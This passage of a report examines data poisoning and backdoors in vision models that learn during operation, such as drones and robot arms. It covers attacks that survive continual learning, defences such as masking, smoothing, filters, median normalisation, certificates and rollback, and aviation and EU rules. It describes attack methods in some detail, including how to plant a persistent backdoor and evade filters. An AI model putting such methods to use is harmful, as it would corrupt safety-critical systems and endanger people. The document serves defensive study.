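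Recovery also depends on what the model sees next. When Cong and colleagues adapted unpoisoned models to one kind of corruption and tested them on another, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. A drone that flies from a poisoned scene straight into fog may not get the data it needs to recover. Averaging a model's weights over time can slow both poisoning and recovery. If each update moves the averaged weights 0.1% of the way towards the current weights, as in one of the defences that *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* tested, it takes 693 updates to remove half of the poisoning's effect from the average.

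The recovery tests measured accuracy on ordinary images after general degradation, so they do not show whether a backdoor would disappear. A model can regain that accuracy and still respond to a trigger.

### Forgetting as accidental repair

In the toy landing model from the drone missions, frames without the attacker's marking left the marking's weight unchanged, so a backdoor could last indefinitely. Real networks use many of the same weights for several purposes, so learning something new can overwrite something old. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and usually treat it as a fault, but it can also accidentally undo the poisoning.

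Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, found that three standard backdoor attacks all failed after a network learned two or three new tasks. They planted each backdoor while the network learned the first of five tasks, each of which involved telling apart two classes of small pictures. At first the trigger made the network mistake a dog for a cat, but as the network learned further tasks, its attention moved from the trigger to the dog's face.

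Researchers in continual learning try to prevent such forgetting. Some of their methods penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and others retrain on stored examples or generated imitations of them. In a small network, Guo and colleagues measured an average weight change between tasks of 3.93 for one method that penalises changes and 9.52 for one that replays stored examples.

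Individual neurons also differed in how much they changed. The researchers picked 200 neurons that were important for the first task and 200 at random, then trained the network on four more tasks. The weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, and those of the random ones by 0.36. A backdoor that relies on the important neurons should therefore last longer.

### How a backdoor can survive

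Guo and colleagues used this observation to design an attack in which the attacker controls the training for only one task, and everyone who trains the network afterwards does so honestly. The attacker first measures how sensitive the network's loss is to each neuron and selects most of the neurons in the top 2%. The attacker then adds a small value to the weights of those neurons and trains the network on images with the trigger, while keeping the loss on ordinary images low.

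They planted this backdoor in the first task by putting a small black square on 5% of the training images. They tested it with six continual-learning methods, two networks and three datasets. It succeeded more than 90% of the time in most of the 36 combinations, and the lowest rate was 82.02%. For the smaller network, the average success rate was 90.6% with methods that protect old weights and 90.7% with methods that replay old data. A second version, in which the attacker alters the code that computes the loss for every task, succeeded about as often.

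These rates should be compared with chance. In two of the datasets, each task has only two classes, so a network that guessed would give the attacker's answer about half the time. On the easiest dataset, the backdoor also showed in the smaller network's accuracy on ordinary images, which was 91% to 93%, compared with 94% to 100% for networks without a backdoor.

Guo and colleagues also report that physical objects can work as triggers, but planting the backdoor still requires control of the training or its code. Someone in the scene cannot choose which neurons will store an association. The results therefore show that a backdoor can survive later learning, but not how often a backdoor learned from the system's surroundings would survive it.

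A system may still preserve such a backdoor without further help from the attacker. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, point out that each of the main ways to prevent forgetting can also protect what the attacker taught the model. A penalty on changes to important weights also discourages changes to a backdoor stored in them. A memory of old examples may contain poisoned ones, which the model then learns from repeatedly. Some systems add a new module for each task and freeze the old ones, so a backdoor in a frozen module stays there.

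The running average shows how a memory of stored examples can prolong the effect of an attack. Suppose genuine readings average 0, and the attacker has left after supplying readings of 20. With a step size of 0.01 and no memory, each new reading reduces the remaining error by 1%, so less than 1% remains after 500 readings. Now suppose half of all updates come from a fixed memory in which one example in ten is poisoned. Poisoned examples then account for 5% of updates, and the average settles at 1 instead of 0. It stays there until someone cleans the memory or newer examples replace the poisoned ones.

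Faster learning would not remove this error, and weaker protection against forgetting has its own drawback. Lin and colleagues note that updates strong enough to erase a backdoor can also damage what the model learned from genuine data.

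## Which filters and learning rules limit the damage?

Designers can limit the damage from poisoning by altering an observation before it reaches the model, deciding whether the model learns from it, restricting what an update can do, or repairing the stored model afterwards. Researchers have mostly tested these defences against digital attacks, in which the attacker hides a faint pattern in some of the images. Several of the defences rest on assumptions that do not hold for a large object in plain view of a drone.

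### Hiding the trigger from the model

A model cannot learn from an object that is removed from its input. In their trial on two industrial robot arms, Zhang and colleagues masked parts of the overhead image that the task did not need. Their software uses clean demonstrations to separate the workpieces and containers from the rest of the work area. It then checks which parts of the image the control network attends to. Before the network computes the next movement, the software overwrites the pixels in any of these parts that look suspicious and lie outside the task area.

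With the trigger in view, the masked arm completed its sorting task in 5 of 5 runs and carried out the attacker's movement in 1 of 5. These add up to six, so either the counts come from separate runs or one run counted as both. Masking slowed the arm slightly when the software ran on a compact onboard computer, from 32 work cycles in ten minutes to 29, but did not slow it on a desktop graphics card.

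The attackers had planted these backdoors before deployment by altering demonstrations, so the test shows that masking can stop a trigger from working, but not that it stops a model from learning one. In principle, it should do that too. If software masked the billboard in the toy traffic-light classifier, the billboard's weight would stay at zero and the model would learn about the lamp faster.

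But the software has to know which parts of the image matter. That is easy above a workbench and harder for a drone that is still learning what its target looks like. The mask also keeps any marking painted on the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that triggers on workpieces would get past their mask, and suggest using depth measurements to find odd surfaces. They have not tested this, and paint adds almost no depth to a surface.

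### Smoothing the image

Another option is to keep the whole image but remove fine detail. Koziak and Guo (2026) tested this in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* with TENT, which adapts a model by making its predictions more confident. Their attacker uses a substitute model to prepare faint patterns that change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels.

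Their own defence, SAFER, makes four altered copies of each image, every one of them smoothed or filtered in some way. It compares the features the network computes for the five versions, discards the version that agrees least with the others, and averages the remaining predictions, giving more weight to versions that agree. TENT then learns from this average. The table shows accuracy on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches:

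| Defence added to TENT | No images attacked | Half attacked | All attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.35% | 53.08% | 27.83% |
| Blur | 85.05% | 58.52% | 37.60% |
| JPEG compression | 84.59% | 80.12% | 75.82% |
| SAFER with a plain average | 84.34% | 80.39% | 76.78% |
| SAFER | 84.55% | 80.75% | 79.83% |

Ordinary JPEG compression produced most of the improvement. The figures also mix poisoning with evasion, because they include accuracy on the attacked images. The accuracy of a frozen model, which learns nothing from the attack, fell from 80% to 38% on the same images.

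SAFER processes five versions of every image, so it needs about five times as much computing. Koziak and Guo say it usually loses one to two points of clean accuracy on PACS and on VLCS, another image collection, but their tables contain larger losses. With a method that learns from pseudo-labels, accuracy on one part of VLCS dropped from 66% to 51%. A variant that relies more on the original image kept 2.5 points more clean accuracy than SAFER when TENT adapted to paintings, but was 23 points less accurate than SAFER when every image was attacked.

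All this depends on smoothing to weaken the attacker's pattern, and smoothing does not weaken a billboard. All five versions would show the same billboard, and SAFER would treat their agreement as a sign of reliability. Even digital attackers can get around the defence. The protection collapsed when Koziak and Guo let the attacker design patterns to survive the random alterations.

### Four filters and when they work

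Instead of changing the observation, a system can refuse to learn from it. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, analysed four standard filters for a linear classifier with two classes. If an example has features x and a label y of +1 or −1, learning from it changes the weights by

ηg × yx

where g is again the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Every accepted example thus pushes the weights in the direction yx, and the filter determines which pushes an attacker can use. The attacker knows the filter, can insert examples anywhere in the stream and wants to bring the weights to a chosen target.

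If the filter accepts short pushes straight towards the target, the number of poisoned examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so each further group of the same size brings the weights about ten times closer to the target. But the accepted pushes can only combine to move the weights in directions that lie between them. If the target lies in any other direction, the weights will not reach it, however many poisoned examples are used.

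For example, an attacker might want to make the weight of a one-weight classifier negative, when genuine positive examples average +3 and genuine negative examples average −3. A filter that accepts positive-labeled examples within 2 of the positive average admits values from 1 to 5, which all push the weight up. A filter that accepts those within 4 also admits −1, and an attacker who repeatedly submits −1 with a positive label can drive the weight below zero. The filter prevents this only if its threshold is smaller than the distance from the class average to zero, here 3.

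| Filter | What it accepts | Can it stop rapid poisoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bound | Examples whose feature vector is no longer than R | No, though a smaller R slows it |
| Labelling oracle | Any input within the norm bound, but a person or an automated method chooses the label | Depends on the labels and the target |
| Distance to centroid | Examples within τ of their class average | Yes, if τ is small enough and the target is opposed to both averages |
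| Slab | Examples close to their class average, measured only along the line between the two averages | Yes, under a similar condition |

In tests on four real datasets, the attacker tried to make the model learn the exact reverse of the correct classifier. Slab did best, and could block the attack even when it accepted 70% to 80% of genuine examples. Wang and colleagues then let the attacker supply a tenth of the stream and counted the model's errors as it learned. The error rate was usually lowest when the filter accepted 70% or 90% of genuine examples and discarded the rest. Stricter filters slowed learning too much, and looser ones let in poisoned data.

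### What these filters accept in a scene

The slab filter's good results depend on the attacker's goal. In the toy traffic-light classifier, the two features are the lamp and the billboard. Without a billboard, red lights average (1, 0) and green lights (−1, 0), so the line between the averages runs along the lamp axis. A red light with the attacker's billboard is at (1, 2). The slab filter measures deviation only along the lamp axis, where it is zero, so it accepts the frame. The centroid filter measures a distance of 2 and rejects the frame if its threshold is below 2.

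An honest labeller, like the Slab filter, can prevent a reversed classifier but not the billboard attack. Because the labels are correct, every push raises the lamp's weight, so the attacker can never make the model read lamps backwards. But every push from a frame with a matching billboard also raises the billboard's weight.

The centroid filter and Slab also need class averages from clean data that the attacker could not tamper with. Wang and colleagues assume that such data exist and that the averages stay fixed. With fixed averages, these filters, like any fixed filter, start to reject genuine data when conditions change, but if the system updates the averages, the attacker can shift them.

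### Why easy problems are safer

A filter only has to slow poisoning enough for genuine data to undo it. How much slowing is enough depends on the task. Wang and colleagues show this with two extreme cases. In both, the attacker can add one poisoned example for every ten genuine ones, and the only filter is a norm bound.

In the easy case, the input is a single number, +1 or −1, and the label is its sign. Any genuine example contains everything the model has to learn, so the model recovers from poisoning almost at once. The attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the genuine examples.

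The hard case has 10,000 features, and each genuine example shows only one of them. A poisoned example can combine all 10,000 and shift every weight a little. With a probability above 99%, the attacker can make the model misclassify at least half of the first million genuine examples, in which each feature appears about 100 times.

The real datasets fell between these extremes. The error rate was lowest for breast cancer data with nine features and highest for film reviews with 100. With weak filters, the attack on the reviews caused more errors than there were poisoned examples. Error rates for two image datasets were in between despite their 784 features, probably because the pictures are all centred and similar in size. A drone's recognition network is closer to the hard case, since an unusual marking may never appear in a genuine frame that could correct what the network learned about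 it.

### Filtering by confidence

Systems that label their own data often learn only from inputs they classify with confidence. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested two such filters on batches in which 20% of the images were malicious. At least 15% of the images that passed were still malicious, because the model tended to classify the attacker's images confidently.

Attackers can also design images to get past a filter that ignores uncertain inputs. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* tested attacks on EATA, which has such a filter, and TENT, which has none. Images designed to confuse the model did great damage to TENT but raised EATA's error rate to only 30%. Images designed to look convincingly like a wrong class raised it to 45%. A marking painted on a vehicle in plain view passes the filter without being designed to.

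### Does it help if two sensors agree?

Wang and colleagues describe a defence that relies on a labelling oracle, which can be automated. They did not test it because they had no suitable labelling functions for their datasets. A distance sensor that labels camera frames counts as such an oracle, but in the simulated obstacle-avoidance mission, a sensor of this kind supplied the false labels.

If the drone had learned only from frames on which its network and the distance sensor agreed, it would at first have rejected the poisoned frames, because the network detected an obstacle below the flight path while the sensor measured a clear path. But it would also have rejected every frame in which the network was wrong and the sensor was right, and the network can learn the most from those frames. With two classes, g is above one half whenever the network and the sensor disagree, so this rule discards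 the examples that would cause the largest updates.

The attacker could also get around the rule by first placing triggers beside a path that really is clear. The network and sensor would agree there, so the network could learn to associate the trigger with "clear". Once that association outweighed the sight of an obstacle, the network and sensor would also agree on the false frames.

Another sensor would provide independent evidence only if it measured the same part of the scene and did not help produce the label. A simpler precaution is to label only the pixels that the labelling sensor measured. The legged robot of Mattamala and colleagues, for instance, labels only the ground it walked on. On a drone with this rule, an obstacle below the flight path would get no label.

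Neither measure helps when the label is correct, as with a bright pattern painted on firm ground.

### Replacing the mean with the median

After a system accepts data, its learning rule can still limit the influence of extreme values. For example, the five readings −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 have a mean and median of 0. If an attacker changes the two highest to 100, the mean rises to 39.4 but the median stays at 0. If the attacker changes a third reading to 100, the median becomes 100.

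Park and colleagues prove that a single malicious value can move a mean by any amount, but the median stays within the range of the genuine values as long as these are in the majority. Their defence, MedBN, replaces the mean with the median in batch normalisation.

In the earlier example of 200 images, an attacker raised one feature by 20 units in ten of them, which moved the mean from 0 to 1. The median would move only to about 0.07, so an image with a value of 0.5 would stay positive after normalization. But MedBN still calculates the spread from squared deviations, which the ten outliers inflate as before. An image with a value of 3 would be normalized to 0.64, hardly better than the 0.45 it got with the mean. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which defended well but greatly reduced accuracy.

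They tested MedBN against an attacker who knows the model, the defence and everyone's images, and wants one particular image misclassified. The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10-C, for a model that only recomputes its batch statistics:

| Malicious images in a batch of 200 | With the mean | With the median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.60% | 7.07% |
| 20 | 42.00% | 10.27% |
| 40 | 84.00% | 19.20% |
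| 60 | 96.67% | 26.80% |
| 80 | 99.47% | 38.27% |

The success rate still rises because the shift, though limited, can be large. If 40% of the values in a batch are extremely high, the median falls at the 83rd percentile of the genuine values, almost one standard deviation above their centre.

MedBN was less effective against general degradation. When an attack put 40 malicious images in each batch throughout the stream, MedBN lowered the error rate on the genuine images from 35% to 27%. Without an attack, MedBN raised the error rate from 14.92% to 15.19% on CIFAR-10-C and from 66.62% to 69.55% on ImageNet-C.

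A running average of the statistics gives similar protection. When the average started from the training data's statistics and each new value kept 80% of the previous one, the targeted attack succeeded 18% of the time with ordinary means and 9% with medians. However, the statistics also adapt more slowly to a real change in conditions.

An attacker in the scene can easily break the majority condition. A batch of 32 frames covers about half a second of video at 60 frames per second, so an object in view will usually appear in all of them. When every image was attacked in Koziak and Guo's tests, TENT's average accuracy on PACS was 25% with medians and 28% without them.

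### Pulling the parameters back

When genuine frames never correct a trigger's weight, as in the toy landing model, a learning rule can still correct it. Random parameter restoration, for example, returns some of the weights to their original values as the model learns. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* names it as a promising defence, along with averaged weights, altered copies of the inputs and confidence thresholds.

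If the learning rule resets a random 1% of the weights to their original values after each update, about half of the weights will have been reset at least once after 69 updates. A backdoor that the attacker no longer reinforces would then fade, even if no genuine frame ever showed the trigger. Everything the model has legitimately learned would fade at the same rate, unless the model kept relearning it from current data. While the attack continues, the poisoned frames keep rebuilding the backdoor.

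### A guarantee against an attacker who adapts

The defences so far have been tested against particular attacks, so a better attack might get through. Bose and colleagues instead calculate a certificate, an upper limit on the damage from any attack within stated rules. They assume that at each update the learner receives a poisoned item with probability ν and otherwise a genuine one from an unchanging distribution. The attacker sees everything that has happened so far and may choose any item from a permitted set. The certificate bounds the long-run average of a loss that the attacker wants to increase.

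The running average with a fixed gate shows how this works. Suppose the gate accepts readings between −1 and 1, genuine readings are spread evenly over that range, the attacker supplies 20% of all readings and the step size is 0.01. The loss is the squared error θ². The calculation also needs an auxiliary function of θ, and V(θ) = 100θ² is a good choice. If θ is positive, the most harmful reading the attacker can supply is 1, and then

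θ² + (expected V after the update) − V(θ) = −0.99θ² + 0.396θ + 0.0047

The right-hand side is largest at θ = 0.2, where it equals 0.044. The same limit holds for negative θ, where the worst reading is −1. When we sum the left-hand side over many updates, all the V terms cancel except the first and the last. The long-run average of θ² therefore cannot exceed 0.044, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.21. If an attacker supplies 1 every time, θ already settles at 0.20, so clever timing gains almost nothing here.

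Any auxiliary function gives a valid limit, but most give one too high to be useful. Bose and colleagues search among quadratic functions, for which a computer can reliably find the best one. They then tune the learner by choosing settings that keep both the ordinary loss and the certified limit low. For averages in 20 dimensions, they tune the random noise added to each update. For linear classifiers, they tune the step size and how strongly each update shrinks the weights.

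The classifiers learned to distinguish pairs of image classes from three collections. Bose and colleagues tuned them on other pairs, such as the digits 4 and 9, before testing them on 1 and 7. The researchers also certified a linear model that scores chatbot answers for helpfulness and correctness. In that test, poorly chosen settings gave high certified limits and left the model vulnerable to actual attacks. The paper presents these results in graphs, without a table of values.

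The certificate covers neither deep networks nor genuine data that drift. It limits the average loss, so a rare but disastrous error could stay within the limit. It also requires a value for ν, which is 1 if a drone follows an attacker's vehicle. The toy calculation then limits the error to 1, which the gate already guarantees. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) also seeks worst-case guarantees. It assumes an attacker who knows the model, the data and the training settings, but who poisons training data rather than reacting to a live system.

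### Cleaning a model that keeps learning

If a backdoor gets in anyway, engineers can return to an earlier copy of the model or try to remove the backdoor by retraining. Zhang and colleagues retrained their robot arm's control network with three different amounts of clean data. With the trigger in view, the arm still carried out the attacker's movement in 3 or 4 of 5 runs and never completed its task.

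Lin and colleagues try to keep backdoors out of a network that learns one task after another. For each task, their system adds a small module to a large pre-trained network and later freezes that module. Before training the module, the system divides the images of each class into two clusters by their features. It keeps the more varied cluster and sets the other aside, on the theory that images with the same trigger resemble one another.

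After training on the images it kept, the system relabels the suspicious ones with its own predictions. It readmits an image if training on it would change the model much as a typical example of the newly assigned class would. To classify a new image, the system uses the module whose stored class averages are closest to the image's features.

In the tests, 5% of the images in every task carried a trigger and a false label. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures, the defence lowered the attack success rate from 27.54% to 0.08%, averaged over three training runs. Accuracy on clean images was about 90% without the defence and 91% with it. The paper reports better results than eleven other methods, but that comparison used one run per method, and the new method trained for six passes over the data while the others were nominally limited to one.

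The relabelling step, which was meant to recover useful data, made little difference in the complete system. Without it, clean accuracy was 91.36% and the attack success rate was 0.14%. Relabelling raised accuracy from 62% to 91% in a separate test, where the system chose its modules less reliably. Most of the benefit in the complete system seems to have come from discarding suspicious images and choosing the right module.

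Someone in the scene could defeat the clustering by poisoning more of the data. The system normally keeps a whole class if the smaller cluster contains more than 35% of the class's images, because such an even split may reflect natural variety. A marking that appears in 40% of a vehicle's frames could therefore pass. The system could also wrongly flag harmless frames as poison if a drone films the same landmark many times from almost the same position.

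The method also needs enough images to form clusters, and it does not split a class with fewer than ten images. The simulated landing drone learned from 32 frames at a time and sorted them into ten categories, so an average category would have had about three frames and the filter would have kept them all. Collecting more frames before each update would give the filter enough images to cluster, but the drone would adapt more slowly.

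## When should a system be allowed to learn in operation?

Most of these defences weaken when one object stays in view for most of the frames a system learns from. Designers therefore first need to decide whether the system should learn at all while it operates. A frozen model cannot learn anything false from its surroundings, but it also cannot adapt to them, so it may fail when conditions change.

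### Which machines learn in use?

The important question is whether the machine, or a service it relies on, learns from what its sensors record during use. The word "adaptive" in a product description is not enough to tell. Adaptive cruise control changes a car's speed to suit the traffic without changing any learned parameter, and a car that improves with every software update may run a frozen model between updates.

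The legged robot of Mattamala and colleagues learns as it walks, the tracker in *T-SiamTPN* replaces its templates in flight, and the vibration monitor retrains itself beside a factory machine. All three come from research papers, which show that learning during operation is possible but not how many machines on sale use it.

Other operators only collect data during operation and retrain later, as many industrial plants do with their attack detectors. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) describes the parts of a typical civilian drone. Its storage holds flight logs, waypoints and telemetry for troubleshooting after the flight. Nothing in that architecture retrains a recognition model in the air, though a manufacturer could add this in software.

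*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) lists "self and continuous learning" among the characteristics of AI that create new uncertainties. The phrase describes the technology in general, so it isn't evidence that any particular car learns as it drives. To find out, a buyer or regulator would have to ask the manufacturer which parameters or stored templates can change after delivery, and whether they change on the machine itself. Without those answers, nobody outside the company can tell whether an attacker in the street could poison the car's model.

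### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

The demonstrations of scene-based poisoning described so far took place in simulators and laboratories. Users poisoned the chatbot Tay while it was in public use, but they did so through text rather than a camera.

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists data poisoning among eight kinds of attack on the vision of cars, but the physical attacks it describes on object detectors and sign classifiers are evasion attacks. In one, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier labelled it 80 km/h. In another, a pattern resembling dirt on the road made a lane-centring system steer left. Gupta and Passerone also cite two real accidents, a fatal one in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot and a self-driving Uber's collision with a pedestrian in Arizona,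 as examples of unreliable perception rather than attacks.

A lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that nobody has tried. The operator of a lost drone may blame the wind, and the crash may have destroyed the poisoned model. If investigators recognised one poisoning in ten on average, there would be about a 5% chance that they missed all of 28 poisonings.

### Four policies and what each leaves open

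| Policy | Adaptation lost | Poisoning route left open |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model | All of it, until the next product version | Only offline poisoning before release |
| Retrain centrally | Anything that changes faster than the release cycle | Objects placed where the machines collect data |
| Test an updated copy before it takes control | Some delay, and good updates that fail the test | Poison that does not affect the test |
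| Update live, with limits and rollback | Changes larger than the limits allow | Slow poison within the limits, which takes effect at once |

Freezing a model does not protect it against evasion, and new conditions can cause errors without any attacker, as when the traffic-light classifier moved to a second town. The operator can sometimes avoid those errors by suspending service. For example, grounding a delivery drone whenever it snows prevents it from missing a snow-covered landing pad, but also stops deliveries. This works only if a person or sensor recognises that conditions have changed.

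Central retraining gives people time to inspect the data, but it delays improvements. Suppose a company retrains its 500 pavement robots every three months, and wet leaves cover the pavements for six weeks in autumn. The robots that film the leaves in October may not get the improved model until January, after the leaves have gone. The same release can also spread a false association from one painted pavement to all 500 robots. Unlike a robot that learns alone, the engineers can compare sites. If they check, a marking that predicts a label at only one address should look suspicious.

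In the third policy, one model steers while a copy learns. At intervals, software tests the copy on labelled images stored on board and replaces the steering model with the copy if it passes. If the drone can process 60 images per second, testing on 1,000 images takes 17 seconds. A copy that kept learning from batches of 32 frames would make 31 more updates in that time, so the software has to save the version it tests and install that one instead of the later, untested version.

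The software can also compare the two models on live frames and report any disagreement. This would reveal a trigger that appears without a real target, because only the updated copy would respond to it. But if the attacker keeps the trigger beside real targets during the learning period, both models give the same correct answer, so the software reports nothing.

Live updating adapts fastest and has the weakest protection. Because small updates add up, limiting the size of each one does little by itself. A limit on how far the model can drift in total from its take-off version holds however long the attack lasts, but it also limits how far the drone can adapt to a real change.

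Rollback requires a copy of the model from before the poisoning began. If the drone saves its model once a minute and keeps the last ten copies, an attack that began fifteen minutes ago has affected all of them. Six copies that are about 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes old take less storage and reach back half an hour. The drone should also keep its take-off version, because nothing it filmed on the current flight can have changed it.

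Restoring an old copy of the model also restores its weaknesses. If the marking is still in view, the drone will learn it again, so a rollback should also suspend learning until someone has examined the scene. If a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, the operator has no reason to order a rollback.

### A release decision when the test lacks the trigger

Suppose a company's delivery drones use model A to recognise landing pads. After a winter of flights, its engineers retrain the model on the new footage and obtain model B. They compare the two on a fixed set of 3,000 images that no outsider could have influenced:

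| Test images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pads on dry ground | 980 recognised | 980 recognised |
| 1,000 pads in snow | 800 recognised | 950 recognised |
| 1,000 patches of ground without a pad | 2 mistaken for a pad | 2 mistaken for a pad |

The company releases a new model if it does no worse on any group of images and better on at least one, so B passes. But someone had laid a yellow tarpaulin beside the pads at several addresses while the drones were filming, and B reports a pad in 90% of images that show the tarpaulin on bare ground.

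None of the test images contains a tarpaulin, so B would have scored the same with or without the backdoor. Its success in the test is therefore no evidence against a backdoor. A test set ten times as large would be no better at detecting one if it still contained no tarpaulin.

The decision then depends on the probability that B has a backdoor, which the test cannot measure. Suppose half of every 1,000 landings take place in snow. B misses 25 of those 500 pads and A misses 100, so releasing B prevents 75 failed deliveries. Suppose also that an attacker with a working backdoor would use it once in the same 1,000 landings, and that a crash costs as much as 1,000 failed deliveries. If B has the backdoor, a 0.9 chance of a crash gives an expected loss equal to 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 failed deliveries. Releasing B is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of a backdoor is below 75/900, or 8.3%.

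If the engineers put that probability at 10%, they should keep A for now and look for more evidence. They could start with the winter footage, because any trigger that B learned from the scene must appear in it. They could list the objects that often lie near pads, place each one on bare ground and photograph it several times. Suppose this search has a 50% chance of exposing a backdoor if B has one. If B passes, the probability falls from 10% to 5.3%, and releasing B becomes the better choice.

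Another option is to let the drone land only when both models detect a pad. This blocks the backdoor, because A does not respond to the tarpaulin. However, B outperforms A in snow only because it detects pads that A misses, and the drone would not land on those.

Releasing the new model, B, to five of the hundred drones first would limit the damage from ordinary faults, which tend to appear within weeks. But an attacker can keep the tarpaulin in the garage until all hundred drones have B.

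Tests of real vehicles can have a similar gap. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that conventional tests cover few conditions and that Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, announces its procedures in advance. A manufacturer could tune a system to the standard dummies without making it reliable for pedestrians who are dressed differently. Newer European rules for automated driving set requirements for a range of conditions without limiting the test cases, and authorities can retest cars already on the market. This makes it harder to prepare for the test, but the inspector still does not know which trigger an attacker has chosen.

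### What do the rules allow?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Under the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, a designer may record data in service and retrain a learned system, but each new version has to go through safety assurance, which limits how often the designer can release updates.

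Nobody can approve each version of a system that learns in operation, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. In its roadmap, the FAA treats this as a research topic and warns that such a system may learn inaccurate information and become less safe than it was at the start. It suggests that active monitoring or recurrent certification may be necessary, possibly under new regulations. The roadmap is a plan and does not itself prohibit anything.

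The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed stricter rules. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA explains that its draft does not permit online learning during operations in certified environments. Developers would have to train models offline and introduce updates through a controlled, documented process. Freezing and central retraining fit these requirements. An onboard copy that takes control after an automatic test probably does not, because it still learns in flight.

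These rules are not yet in force. The proposal is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

EASA limits the use of even frozen models. In its March 2024 guidance, it initially accepts supervised learning only outside the two highest assurance levels for aircraft equipment, which cover functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. A draft from EASA (2026), on which comments closed in August, adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. Including reinforcement learning does not permit learning in flight, since developers can carry it out entirely in a simulator before release.

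The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not ban learning after release. For high-risk systems that continue to learn, Article 15 requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A drone that trains on its own mistaken labels creates this kind of feedback. The article also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which seems to include frames that a drone learns from in flight.

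Article 43 adds that changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and the first assessment covered them. A system can therefore keep learning without a new assessment after every update. This works for legitimate learning, but gradual poisoning could also stay within the declared changes, in which case it would not prompt a new assessment.

The requirements of Article 15 do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* describes an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes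 that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026.

The requirements apply to aircraft and road vehicles through sector law, so neither date directly binds their manufacturers. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA presents its draft rules as a response to the Act's high-risk requirements. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover the drone that tracks tanks.

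NIST's taxonomy of attacks gives assessors a shared vocabulary but sets no conditions for release. An assessor who followed its division into training and deployment stages too literally might check for poisoning before deployment and only for evasion afterwards. A system needs both checks for as long as it keeps learning in operation.

### What would a ban give up?

The case for banning learning in operation is strongest where a single error can kill and where nobody can test in advance the versions of the model that learning will produce. But a frozen model is not always safer. In the tests on small corrupted images, the model that did not adapt made more errors than CoTTA did while an attacker was poisoning CoTTA's inputs. That comparison does not include backdoor attacks.

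Some machines can learn for a short period under supervision and then stop learning. The operator of the legged robot, for example, could end the learning after the first few minutes, test the robot on known surfaces and let it learn again only when the ground changed. This gives an attacker less time but makes it easier to predict when the robot will be learning. The loudspeaker in the fan experiment corrupted the model during such a training period, so whoever supervises the learning has to watch the surroundings as well as the machine.

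The FAA recommends gaining early experience with AI where the risks are lower, and names small uncrewed aircraft as ideal for this. A small drone usually does less harm in a crash than an airliner does, but strangers can get much closer to what it films. A delivery drone lands in customers' gardens, where an attacker could place objects for it to film, while an airliner at cruising altitude passes few such objects. Trials over a fenced test range would show how well a delivery drone adapts, but not how easily someone in one of those gardens could poison its training data.
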